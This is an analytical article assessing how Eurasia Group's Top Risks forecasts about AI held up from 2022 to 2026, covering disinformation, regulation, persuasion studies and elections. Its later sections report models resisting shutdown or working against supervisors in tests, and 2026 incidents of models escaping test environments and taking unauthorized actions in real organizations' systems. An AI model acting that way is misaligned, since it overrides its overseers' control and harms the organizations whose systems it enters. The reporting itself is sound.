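# Eurasia Group's Top Risks report and its forecasts about AI

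## How the report is made and where it has ranked AI

Top Risks is an annual list of the ten political risks that Eurasia Group, a New York consultancy, considers most important for the coming year. Ian Bremmer, the firm's founder and president, writes it with Cliff Kupchan, its chairman, and they publish it in early January. Artificial intelligence has had its own entry in every edition from 2023 to 2026, at #3, #4, #8 and #8.

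### The firm and the first edition

Eurasia Group was founded in 1998 and sells advice on political risk, meaning how elections, wars, sanctions or new laws could affect a client's business. In the press release for its 2008 list, the company said it had 85 full-time staff and that its clients were financial institutions, multinational corporations and governments (Eurasia Group, 2008). It also owns GZERO Media, a news and events company it launched in 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Eurasia Group*. The name comes from "G-Zero", Bremmer's term for a world that no country or group of countries is willing and able to lead.

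The first edition is hard to date. The archive of Eurasia Group's *News releases* begins with a note to clients of 2 January 2007, *Ian Bremmer, President of Eurasia Group, outlines top political risks for 2007*, in which Bremmer (2007) ranked seven risks, with Iran first. Counting from that note, the 2026 edition is the twentieth, which fits the statement in GZERO Media's *The Top Risks of 2026 with Ian Bremmer & Eurasia Group* that the new report would mark 20 years of the forecast. But in an early 2024 interview, Big Think's *10 biggest world threats of 2024, ranked*, Bremmer guessed "15 or 16 years", which implies a later start. A disclosure in GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* suggests an earlier one, because it notes that Willis Sparks had contributed to the reports for 20 years, or since about 2005. Perhaps clients received lists before the press did. The 2007 edition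 is the earliest with a public text, so 2007 is the safest date to use.

### From candidate risks to a ranked list

Eurasia Group does not appear to have published an account of who proposes the candidate risks or who decides their order. Bremmer and Kupchan sign the report, but a wider team appears to contribute. The 2008 press release credits the firm's researchers with some of the judgements, and GZERO Media's *A look back at “Top Risks 2022”* credits its China analysts, alongside Bremmer and Kupchan, with the warning about China's zero-COVID policy.

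Bremmer has been more open about the criteria, though they have changed. In Eurasia Group's *The Top 5 Risks of 2015*, he named probability, impact and relevance to that year, and added that the impact must be one that markets currently underappreciate. In Big Think's *The 10 biggest world threats of 2023, ranked*, he said the risks are "ranked in terms of impact, imminence, and likelihood". AlterNet reported the same three criteria from his video on the 2026 list, along with a rule that a risk must have global implications.

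In the 2023 interview, however, Bremmer also described the risks as ones whose effects governments, businesses and citizens do not anticipate. If surprise is still a criterion, a risk can fall in the ranking because everyone has started to talk about it, which may have happened to AI after 2023.

Bremmer and Kupchan keep revising the report until just before publication. The 2026 edition came out on Monday 5 January. On the Friday before, their draft still said that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was likely to be removed during the year. US forces then captured him, and Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) rewrote the entry and printed the old paragraph in a box beside it. The firm has also revised a report after publication, reissuing the 2020 edition that March to take account of the coronavirus.

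The report follows its ten entries with "red herrings", widely feared risks that the authors expect to cause little serious trouble that year. None of these was about AI from 2022 to 2026, although the 2023 set included a "tech tit-for-tat". In the 2026 red herrings, Bremmer and Kupchan cite heavy AI investment when they argue that investors will not abandon American assets.

Eurasia Group seems never to have published its scores for the three criteria or the weights it gives them. The omission matters more for AI than for most subjects, because AI's impact tends to look large and its timing less certain. In an invented example with scores out of ten, AI gets 9 for impact, 6 for likelihood and 3 for imminence, while a trade dispute gets 5, 7 and 8. The dispute leads by 20 to 18 if the criteria have equal weights, but AI leads by 27 to 25 if impact counts double.

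The firm does score other things. The 2026 report has a chart that places Trump administration actions on two numbered scales, and the firm promises a separate note on method. KPMG's *Top Risks 2022* (2022) describes how the accounting and advisory firm worked with Eurasia Group in March 2022 to assess that year's list, which was already in print. They used likelihood, impact, speed and "contagion", meaning how readily one risk sets off others. They picked the US midterm elections, #3 on the list, as the most influential risk. They expected Russia, at #5, to stay relatively isolated from the other risks, though it had invaded Ukraine the month before. Because the assessment came after the ranking, it does not explain the original order, but it does show how much a ranking depends on its criteria.

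### The technology entries, 2022 to 2026

The claims below condense Eurasia Group's own summaries: *Technopolar world* (2022), *Top Risks 2023* (2023), *Top Risks 2025* (2025), and its 2024 and 2026 press releases.

| Year | Rank | Entry | Claim in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | #2 | Technopolar world | Big technology companies, not governments, run digital space, and they govern it badly |
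| 2023 | #3 | Weapons of mass disruption | New technologies will help autocrats undermine democracy abroad and stifle dissent at home |
| 2024 | #4 | Ungoverned AI | Regulation will falter while more powerful models spread beyond governments' control |
| 2025 | #8 | AI unbound | Light regulation and weak international cooperation will let AI's capabilities and risks grow unchecked |
| 2026 | #8 | AI eats its users | Leading AI companies, under pressure to justify their valuations, will adopt business models that harm society |
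| 2026 | #2 | Overpowered | China leads in the electrical technologies on which AI and much else depend, and the US is falling behind |

The 2022 entry is more about the companies that own AI than about AI. Bremmer uses "technopolar" to describe an order in which large technology companies hold powers that states once held. The entry mostly discusses platforms, the metaverse and blockchain, and it mentions AI briefly as one of several matters on which companies and governments would fail to agree on rules.

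A count of AI rankings tends to miss "Overpowered," which is about what Bremmer and Kupchan call the "electric stack": batteries, motors, power electronics and the computing built into them. They argue that AI needs huge amounts of electricity to train and run, and that China generates 2.5 times as much as the United States. By their figures, China added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. New American projects in key markets wait more than eight years on average for a grid connection. In their view, American companies are trying to build the best models, while China treats intelligence as a commodity that is valuable only when someone can power it and use it in cars, drones and factories. The 2026 list therefore had the race to deploy AI near the top and harm to AI's users near the bottom.

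Neither the seven risks in the 2007 report nor the nine in the 2008 report included AI. In January 2018, the introduction to Carnegie Council's *Top Risks and Ethical Decisions 2018 with Eurasia Group's Ian Bremmer* (2018) listed AI among current dangers, alongside China and Donald Trump. This is evidence that Bremmer's hosts linked AI to his list, but it doesn't show whether the 2018 edition ranked AI separately.

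### How to read a fall from fourth to eighth

CBS News' *International leadership, Trump's presidency and AI named as geopolitical risks for 2025* noted that AI had fallen from the top five to eighth place in a year. The drop could suggest that Eurasia Group had become less worried about AI. Bremmer has interpreted a low rank that way. When "Divided States of America" ranked eighth in 2023, he told Big Think that it had almost missed the list and that "we are not panicking".

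But a rank only compares a risk with the others on the same list. The scores in this table are invented, and the letters stand for any other risks.

| Risk | Score, year 1 | Rank | Score, year 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| B | 85 | 2 | 85 | 2 |
| C | 75 | 3 | 79 | 6 |
| AI | 70 | 4 | 76 | 8 |
| D | 68 | 5 | 84 | 3 |
| E | 64 | 6 | 82 | 4 |
| F | 60 | 7 | 80 | 5 |
| G | 58 | 8 | 78 | 7 |
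| H | 55 | 9 | 57 | 9 |
| I | 50 | 10 | 52 | 10 |

AI's score rises by six points, but its rank falls by four places because D, E, F and G rise faster. Without published scores, nobody outside the firm can tell whether this happened or the authors became less worried about AI.

The real lists are even harder to compare because most of the entries change every January. The AI entries also change, from autocrats using disinformation (#3 in 2023) to companies exploiting their own users (#8 in 2026). These are different dangers, so the change in rank does not measure how either one has developed.

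### Why nobody can compute a score for accuracy

Eurasia Group calls Top Risks its "annual forecast", but Bremmer and Kupchan wrote at the end of the 2023 edition that "it's not about prediction". They described the exercise as an honest account of where the world stands, which then rules out some outcomes. They also promised to return in December to see how they had done.

The usual yardstick for a forecaster is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

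Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average score over many events. With enough forecasts, one can also test calibration by checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

These scores can't be calculated without a probability, *p*. According to GZERO Media's summary of the 2022 list, diplomacy would "probably" prevent a full Russian invasion of Ukraine. If "probably" meant 55%, the forecast's penalty was 0.30. If it meant 90%, the penalty was 0.81. The word could mean either, so neither number is the forecast's true score.

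A forecast can be hard to score even when it states a probability. In 2008 the firm put the odds at 70–30 that the United States would "muddle through" its turn away from globalization. The lists rarely include such numbers, but scoring this one requires first deciding what would count as failing to muddle through. Even then, one forecast could not show whether Bremmer's 70% estimates are generally too high or too low.

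### The year-end reviews

The firm keeps its December promise in its own publications, with reviews by people who helped make the forecasts. Bremmer and Sparks, then the firm's Global Macro Director, reviewed the 2018 list in Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2018* (2018). More recent reviews have appeared at GZERO Media. The 2022 review is unsigned, but its writer disclosed having contributed to the reports for 18 years, which matches the 20 years given for Sparks in the 2024 review. Bremmer wrote the 2023 review, *Hold us accountable*. The 2025 review, GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, is listed under Sparks's name in his author archive, RealClearWorld's *Willis Sparks*.

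Eurasia Group's reviews of its own forecasts do admit some errors. Bremmer called the 2023 energy forecast that year's biggest miss, and Sparks picked the predicted breakdown between the United States and China as the least accurate call of 2025. These admissions are probably the most reliable part of the reviews, because the writers had no reason to invent them. The praise deserves more caution, as do the omissions. For example, the 2022 review gave no verdict on "Technopolar world", the second-highest risk of its year.

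### A test that needs no probabilities

A reader can still do a cruder check by taking a sentence from the January text that an outsider could verify, giving it a deadline of 31 December unless the report gives another, and then assigning it one of four marks.

- Happened within the year. For 2025, Bremmer and Kupchan warned that Iranian moves that alarmed Israel would bring Israeli and American strikes, and a 12-day war followed that year.
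- Happened later. Sparks wrote that the 2025 AI entry "may have been a bit early". An early forecast may show insight, but a company that planned around it prepared for the wrong year.
- Did not happen. In 2023 the authors expected oil to pass $100 a barrel by the end of the year. It peaked just under $95.
- Cannot be judged. In "Overpowered", the gap between China and the United States was to become "impossible to ignore" in 2026. No observation would settle that.

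Many entries make several claims, and each claim needs its own score. "Ungoverned AI" makes at least three: that regulation would falter, that companies would stay largely unconstrained, and that powerful models would spread beyond government control. Any score for a 2026 claim is provisional until the year ends.

The marks also don't reflect how difficult each forecast was. Sparks called the 2025 forecast of continued Russian hostility towards Europe an "easy call", and a forecaster can earn many correct marks by predicting that existing trends will continue. It therefore matters how much of each AI claim that came true was already visible in January.

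## The 2023 and 2024 entries on disinformation and weak regulation

Bremmer and Kupchan published their first entry on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) in January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had the chatbot write the title. The entry describes what AI would do to politics and business. The 2024 entry explains why governments would fail to control it and puts disinformation first among the dangers that would follow.

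### From cheap content to lost trust

Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) argues that anyone with a little technical skill can now make realistic text, pictures and video at almost no cost. The volume of content therefore grows exponentially, most citizens can no longer reliably tell fact from fiction, and trust erodes. In this account, demagogues gain because they can run large numbers of human-like bots cheaply. Autocrats gain better propaganda and surveillance, and saboteurs can hurt a company by impersonating its executives or simulating a wave of angry customers. Social media platforms spread such content because they earn money from engagement.

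In the introduction to the same report, Bremmer and Kupchan blamed a few technology owners who understood little about the social effects of their decisions. They said it was "unclear" whether a technology billionaire was a bigger threat to stability than Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping.

A series of steps is less likely to happen in full than any one step is to happen. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The most disputed step is that more false content leads more people to believe it. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that false content was already plentiful before generative AI, and that its reach depends on how many people want it. If they are right, a tenfold increase in supply might change very little.

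### Whether GPT-4 could pass for a person

Eurasia Group forecast that OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 would "reliably pass" the Turing test in 2023. In the test, a judge chats by text with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, tested this on the public that same year. They analysed 4,730 games, in which each judge had up to five minutes with one partner. GPT-4's results depended heavily on its instructions. Judges took it for a person in about half the games with the best prompt, which told it to be young, sassy and bad at spelling, and in 6% with the worst. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, then ran a randomized version and counted the result as a pass for GPT-4.

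UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a harder test by the same researchers. The judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the person. If judges could not tell them apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

| Test | Model | Judges took it for a person | Judges took real people for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2023, one partner | GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20% | 66% |
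| Jones and Bergen, 2023, one partner | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024, one partner | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| UC San Diego, two partners | GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% |
| UC San Diego, two partners | GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% | 27% |

The forecast was wrong about GPT-3. Even its successor, GPT-3.5, did slightly worse than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that fooled judges in 22% of games. "Reliably" was too strong for GPT-4 in 2023. The claim came true with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though that model's success rate fell to 36% when it wasn't given a character to play.

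Newer results depend on the medium. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a test in Finnish with only 36 games, judges' final answers were right 47% of the time and wrong 44% of the time. People still had an advantage in speech early in 2026, when human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were right 73% of the time.

These experiments support the part of the forecast about human-like bots. They provide less evidence about whether citizens can tell fact from fiction, because a judge can mistake a machine for a person without believing anything false about politics.

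### Elections and markets in 2023

Eurasia Group expected AI to play a part in the general elections in Spain and Pakistan and in the early US primary season. It named Poland's parliamentary election as the most obvious target for Russia.

The best-known user of AI in Poland was Civic Platform, the main opposition party, not a Russian actor. In August 2023 it released a video in which a cloned voice of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki read from leaked emails, at first without labeling the voice as AI-generated. The opposition won enough seats that October to form a government, though there is little reason to attribute the result to the video.

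Pakistan did not vote until February 2024. In the most prominent use of AI there, the party of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister, cloned his voice to deliver a speech at an online rally in December 2023, using text he had approved. Khan was using the technology to get around state pressure, which is nearly the reverse of the entry's account of autocrats. In the United States, Ron DeSantis's campaign shared fake pictures of Donald Trump embracing the health official Anthony Fauci in June 2023. Spain's July election seems to have produced no case as well known as these.

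AI entered politics in the year Top Risks forecast, and in most of the places it named. There is no comparable evidence for its further claim that AI would give demagogues a structural advantage.

The forecast about markets did slightly better. Eurasia Group had predicted "market-moving effects", and a small one came on 22 May 2023, when a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter and the S&P 500 index of US shares dipped by about 0.3% before recovering within minutes. But hoaxes could move markets without AI. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House, which briefly knocked nearly 1% off the same index. The impersonation of executives led to a large loss early in 2024, when a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

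Bremmer's own review of the 2023 list mentions none of these cases. For GZERO Media, Bremmer wrote that the AI entry was where the firm had been "furthest ahead of the curve", because very few leaders had been thinking about AI a year earlier and now it was on every government's agenda. That is evidence of attention, and governments can give a great deal of attention to a harm that has not happened. When the review turns to harm it moves into the future tense: AI "will enable" mass disinformation and "fuel public mistrust". The entry had promised much of this for 2023. (Whether other forecasters spotted AI as early is a separate matter.)

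### Why governments would fall behind

A year later, Eurasia Group (2024) began by listing recent successes in AI governance. American AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, most of the G20 had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Union had agreed on its AI Act. The firm still expected the gap between AI and its regulation to widen, for four reasons.

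- Politics: governments would settle for rules so modest that companies did not feel them as a constraint.
- Inertia: leaders would move on to wars and the economy until a crisis forced AI back on to the agenda.
- Defection: as the rewards grew, governments and companies would abandon non-binding promises or never make them.
- Technological speed: the models would improve faster than anyone could write rules for them.

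The first reason fits American events well. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models. The same month the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI in campaign advertising. The reason fits Europe less well, since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, although most of its duties would apply only in later years. Sixteen American states had also passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns by December 2024, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that at least 29 have limits on AI in campaign advertisements.

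"Ungoverned" was also too strong a word. GZERO Media's *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech* (2024) covers the report's launch event, where the former European legislator Marietje Schaake pointed out that discrimination was already illegal and that antitrust law already existed. Within weeks, American regulators applied an existing law to AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got automated calls in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden telling them not to vote in the primary. In February, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible for the calls $6 million.

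Defection was less common in 2024 than the firm expected. Sixteen companies signed new voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May. The clearest broken promise was at OpenAI, which that month dissolved its team for controlling very advanced AI, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of the company's computing power. The large government defection came just after the forecast year, in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

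### Doubling every six months

To show how fast the technology was moving, the firm wrote that AI capabilities were doubling "roughly every six months", three times faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. If something doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

Doubling every six months gives fourfold growth in a year (2²), while Moore's law, with an 18-month doubling time, gives about 1.6-fold growth (2^(2/3)). "Three times faster" is therefore correct for the doubling time, but it understates how quickly the two curves separate.

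| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold |

The difficulty is that "capabilities" have no natural unit. The firm may have been thinking of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling about every six months. But computation is an input, and a model trained with four times as much is not four times as capable in any obvious sense.

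In 2025 the evaluation group METR published a more direct measure of capability. It timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimated how long a task each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR updated its estimate for the period since 2023 to a doubling every four months or a little more. By this measure the forecast was about right, and if anything too slow, but the measure covers only a narrow range of work.

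The specific prediction attached to it was wrong. Eurasia Group wrote that GPT-5 was "set to come out this year", but OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, more than seven months after the end of 2024. The firm correctly added that something better would make GPT-5 obsolete in a matter of months. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

### New countries and new companies

The second danger in the 2024 entry was proliferation. The United States and China had dominated AI until then, but the firm expected new countries and companies to "develop and acquire" breakthrough capabilities in 2024 and open-source models to help rogue actors.

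This happened for companies. DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese laboratory, released a model in December 2024 that competed with the best American ones, and Meta published a very large model that anyone could download. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Meta model for military intelligence work, which is close to what the entry described.

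The evidence is weaker for countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe. The best-known newcomers, Mistral in France and the Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates, had already appeared in 2023. Many more countries could get good models by downloading them, but very few could build one.

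### Disinformation as the trigger of a democratic crisis

The boldest claim in the 2024 entry was that "AI-created and algorithm-driven disinformation" was more likely than any other factor to cause a crisis in global democracy. Eurasia Group wrote this at the start of a year in which, by its count, four billion people would vote.

Most people who looked for damage from AI disinformation in the 2024 elections found little. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, searched for viral AI fakes and found 16 in the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024) reported that the institute saw almost no evidence of an effect on the results. The Abundance Institute's *Part V* used about 42 weeks of data from before the US election and found no sign that generative AI had harmed the process or the outcome,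 though the Abundance Institute favours emerging technologies and was arguing against alarm.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world that WIRED magazine had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI. Many campaigns used the technology openly. The Social Science Research Council lists four losing candidates who used AI: three US presidential candidates who offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania who used a synthetic telephone caller.

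Other researchers were more pessimistic. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, collected 215 incidents from the 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024. It found at least one incident in 80% of those countries and judged the role of AI harmful in 69% of the incidents. NPR (2024) quoted a concern about "a general polluting of the information ecosystem", in which people gave up. One of NPR's examples was Indonesia, where the Golkar party used AI to make the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, appear to endorse its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law won the presidency with Golkar's support.

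These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the panel counted whether AI was present and what kind of role it played, while the more reassuring studies mostly examined whether it reached many people or changed a result. AI was present in most elections and, as far as anyone can show, decided none of them, though the evidence that it decided none is uncertain. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports a general consensus that AI was not widely used to deceive American voters, but calls the available evidence "snapshots". Private messages and small targeted campaigns would be easy to miss.

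Romania's 2024 presidential election came closest to the forecast. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with low poll numbers, won the first round on 24 November. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, after the president had declassified intelligence files on the campaign. The files described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, along with payments to influencers. Fabricated pictures or voices were not central to the case. The election is therefore the firm's best evidence if "AI-created and algorithm-driven" includes content that TikTok's recommendation system merely spread, but it hardly counts if AI also had to create the content.

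That same week, on 3 December, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, set off a crisis in another democracy by declaring martial law, which parliament voted down within hours. His order was an old kind of threat to an elected legislature. Nobody can properly score a claim about what was *likelier*, but the two crises of December 2024 do not support it.

GZERO Media's review of the 2024 list says AI distorted politics "in places like Romania, South Korea, and Pakistan", but does not explain how. It acknowledges that the technologies "remain in their infancy" and predicts far greater disruption later. It does not address the claim about a crisis of democracy, the fact that GPT-5 had not appeared, or whether regulation had faltered.

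### Persuasion in the laboratory and in the 2026 midterms

Experiments in 2025 gave the firm's case some support after the 2024 elections had not. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for ordinary political advertisements. In Canada and Poland the shifts among opposition voters were about 10 points.

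Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Eurasia Group's entries described a flood of fakes, while the experiments show a different danger, which is how persuasive a long, well-informed argument with one person can be. Such an argument also needs a voter who is willing to have it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's election. Most people who bring politics to a chatbot ask for plain facts, and in one audit about 92 to 95% of answers about how and where to vote were accurate.

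The November 2026 midterms were the first US elections with large-scale AI advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 AI advertisements by early September. By October the project had found 220, worth $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. That $187 million was under 2% of all campaign advertising, which Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) puts at more than $10 billion.

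One of the main targets was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. An advertisement from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis. It used real past remarks in an invented scene, and an on-screen notice said AI had generated some of it. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

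Talarico won, and News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) describes "sweeping victories" for the Democrats. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded that the advertisements did not move voters. The result fits that conclusion but cannot prove it, since the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

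Foreign operations also continued. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. The operatives wrote the stories with ChatGPT, and legitimate outlets published some of them before OpenAI stopped the operation. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves.

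The forecast about trust is the hardest to test. In a March 2026 poll that FiftyPlusOne cites, 85% of Americans expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The poll measures suspicion, and people can be suspicious of AI without having been fooled by it. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily says the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss real material as a deepfake. If he is right, warnings about AI disinformation, including those in Top Risks, cause part of the damage.

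In 2026, election officials' more immediate worry was interference by the federal government. They spent months preparing for it, according to Huseman (2026) in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, but it did not come on election day. Experts thought the decisive margins had helped.

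## The 2025 and 2026 entries on autonomous AI and commercial pressure

"AI unbound" (2025) is about powerful systems that governments do not restrain and people may fail to control. "AI eats its users" (2026) is about companies that need revenue and get it in ways that harm their users' attention, privacy and judgement.

### From weak rules to a "breakout"

Bremmer and Kupchan (2025) expected the few existing rules on AI to erode during the year. Governments feared losing the economic benefits, and technology executives who had once warned about the risks were playing them down. Distrust between Washington and Beijing would make safety agreements unlikely. The race to build better models would then speed up and produce AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human supervision. People would use agents to manipulate markets and spread disinformation, and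 the most advanced models would increasingly resist human control.

The last step was a growing risk of a catastrophic accident or an uncontrollable "breakout". Bremmer and Kupchan thought this was more dangerous because AI was entering healthcare, finance and weapons. In one example, a system that optimizes supply chains accidentally causes shortages of essential goods. They doubted that anything would constrain developers until data, computing power, energy or money ran short.

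### Rules and agreements in 2025

The first forecast came true within weeks, at least in the United States. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, as he had promised. At the Paris AI summit in February, which its French hosts had renamed the "AI Action Summit", the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, although the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models had taken effect in August.

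American states, by contrast, added rules for AI developers. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. In September Newsom, who had vetoed California's SB 1047 a year earlier, signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December.

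Bremmer and Kupchan had noted in passing that the California bill might make a comeback, and they were right that Congress would pass no comprehensive law. Overall, though, they forecast erosion "rather than strengthening" in 2025, but the states strengthened their rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which suggests that he also thought those laws mattered.

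Bremmer and Kupchan correctly forecast that the United States and China would reach no significant agreement on AI safety in 2025, but their reason was wrong. They expected rapidly worsening relations to prevent an agreement. By GZERO Media's own account, the two sides instead came to manage their tensions better. They still reached no agreement, so distrust may have mattered less than lack of interest.

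### Agents, control and electricity

Agents spread in 2025 as forecast, especially in programming. Anthropic had already released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, so this trend was clear by January. No well-known case of market manipulation by agents followed. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organizations. This was the most serious known misuse, and Bremmer and Kupchan had not listed it.

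Several research groups and companies also reported that models had interfered with attempts to shut them down or worked against the people supervising them. These results fit the forecast of "increasing signs" of resistance, but they came from artificial tests, and researchers disagreed about whether the models were protecting themselves or just trying to finish a task.

In a box, the report predicted that electricity would limit AI even though regulation would not. Electricity did become more expensive to secure. A July 2025 auction for generating capacity in PJM, the largest American grid, set a record price. The box also put the energy use of a typical chatbot query at roughly ten times that of a Google search, but this figure was out of date. In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the older estimate and about equal to Google's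 own old figure for a search.

### Why the review called the forecast early

GZERO Media's year-end review called this the hardest of the ten risks to evaluate, because so much AI development happens out of view. It judged the forecast to be early because China had forced the Trump administration to allow chip exports and the Communist Party had shown that it could manage any political threat from AI.

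Neither reason has much to do with the forecast. The chip exports show that Beijing had bargaining power. If they are relevant to "AI unbound" at all, they support it, because Washington was loosening one of its few restrictions on AI. The Communist Party's control of Chinese politics is little help in judging whether most governments regulated lightly, whether agents spread, or whether an accident became more likely. The review could have checked all three from public sources but did not.

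### The incidents of 2026

The verdict of "early" now looks better than the reasons for it, because something like a breakout happened the following year. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

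The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. It also gave METR wide access to investigate independently.

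In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic announced a fourth incident of its own on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search, which used AI agents to scan 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents.

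OpenAI's case is the closest to a literal breakout, while the models in Anthropic's four cases already had a way out. Nobody has shown that any of these models permanently escaped human control, and the damage was far from catastrophic. On the four-mark test, a mild version of the 2025 forecast counts as "happened later". The claim that the *risk* would grow in 2025 cannot be judged.

### Whether it took a crisis to revive attention

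*Ungoverned AI*, Eurasia Group's 2024 entry, predicted that once governments' attention drifted, it would take "a major crisis" to bring AI back to the fore. Attention did drift, as the Paris summit showed, so the prediction is wrong if attention returned after something smaller.

California and New York had passed their AI laws before any of the 2026 incidents. Illinois followed in July with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The incidents almost certainly came too late to shape that law. By 31 August, Bremmer was describing AI as one of the most politically charged issues in America (*Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, 2026).

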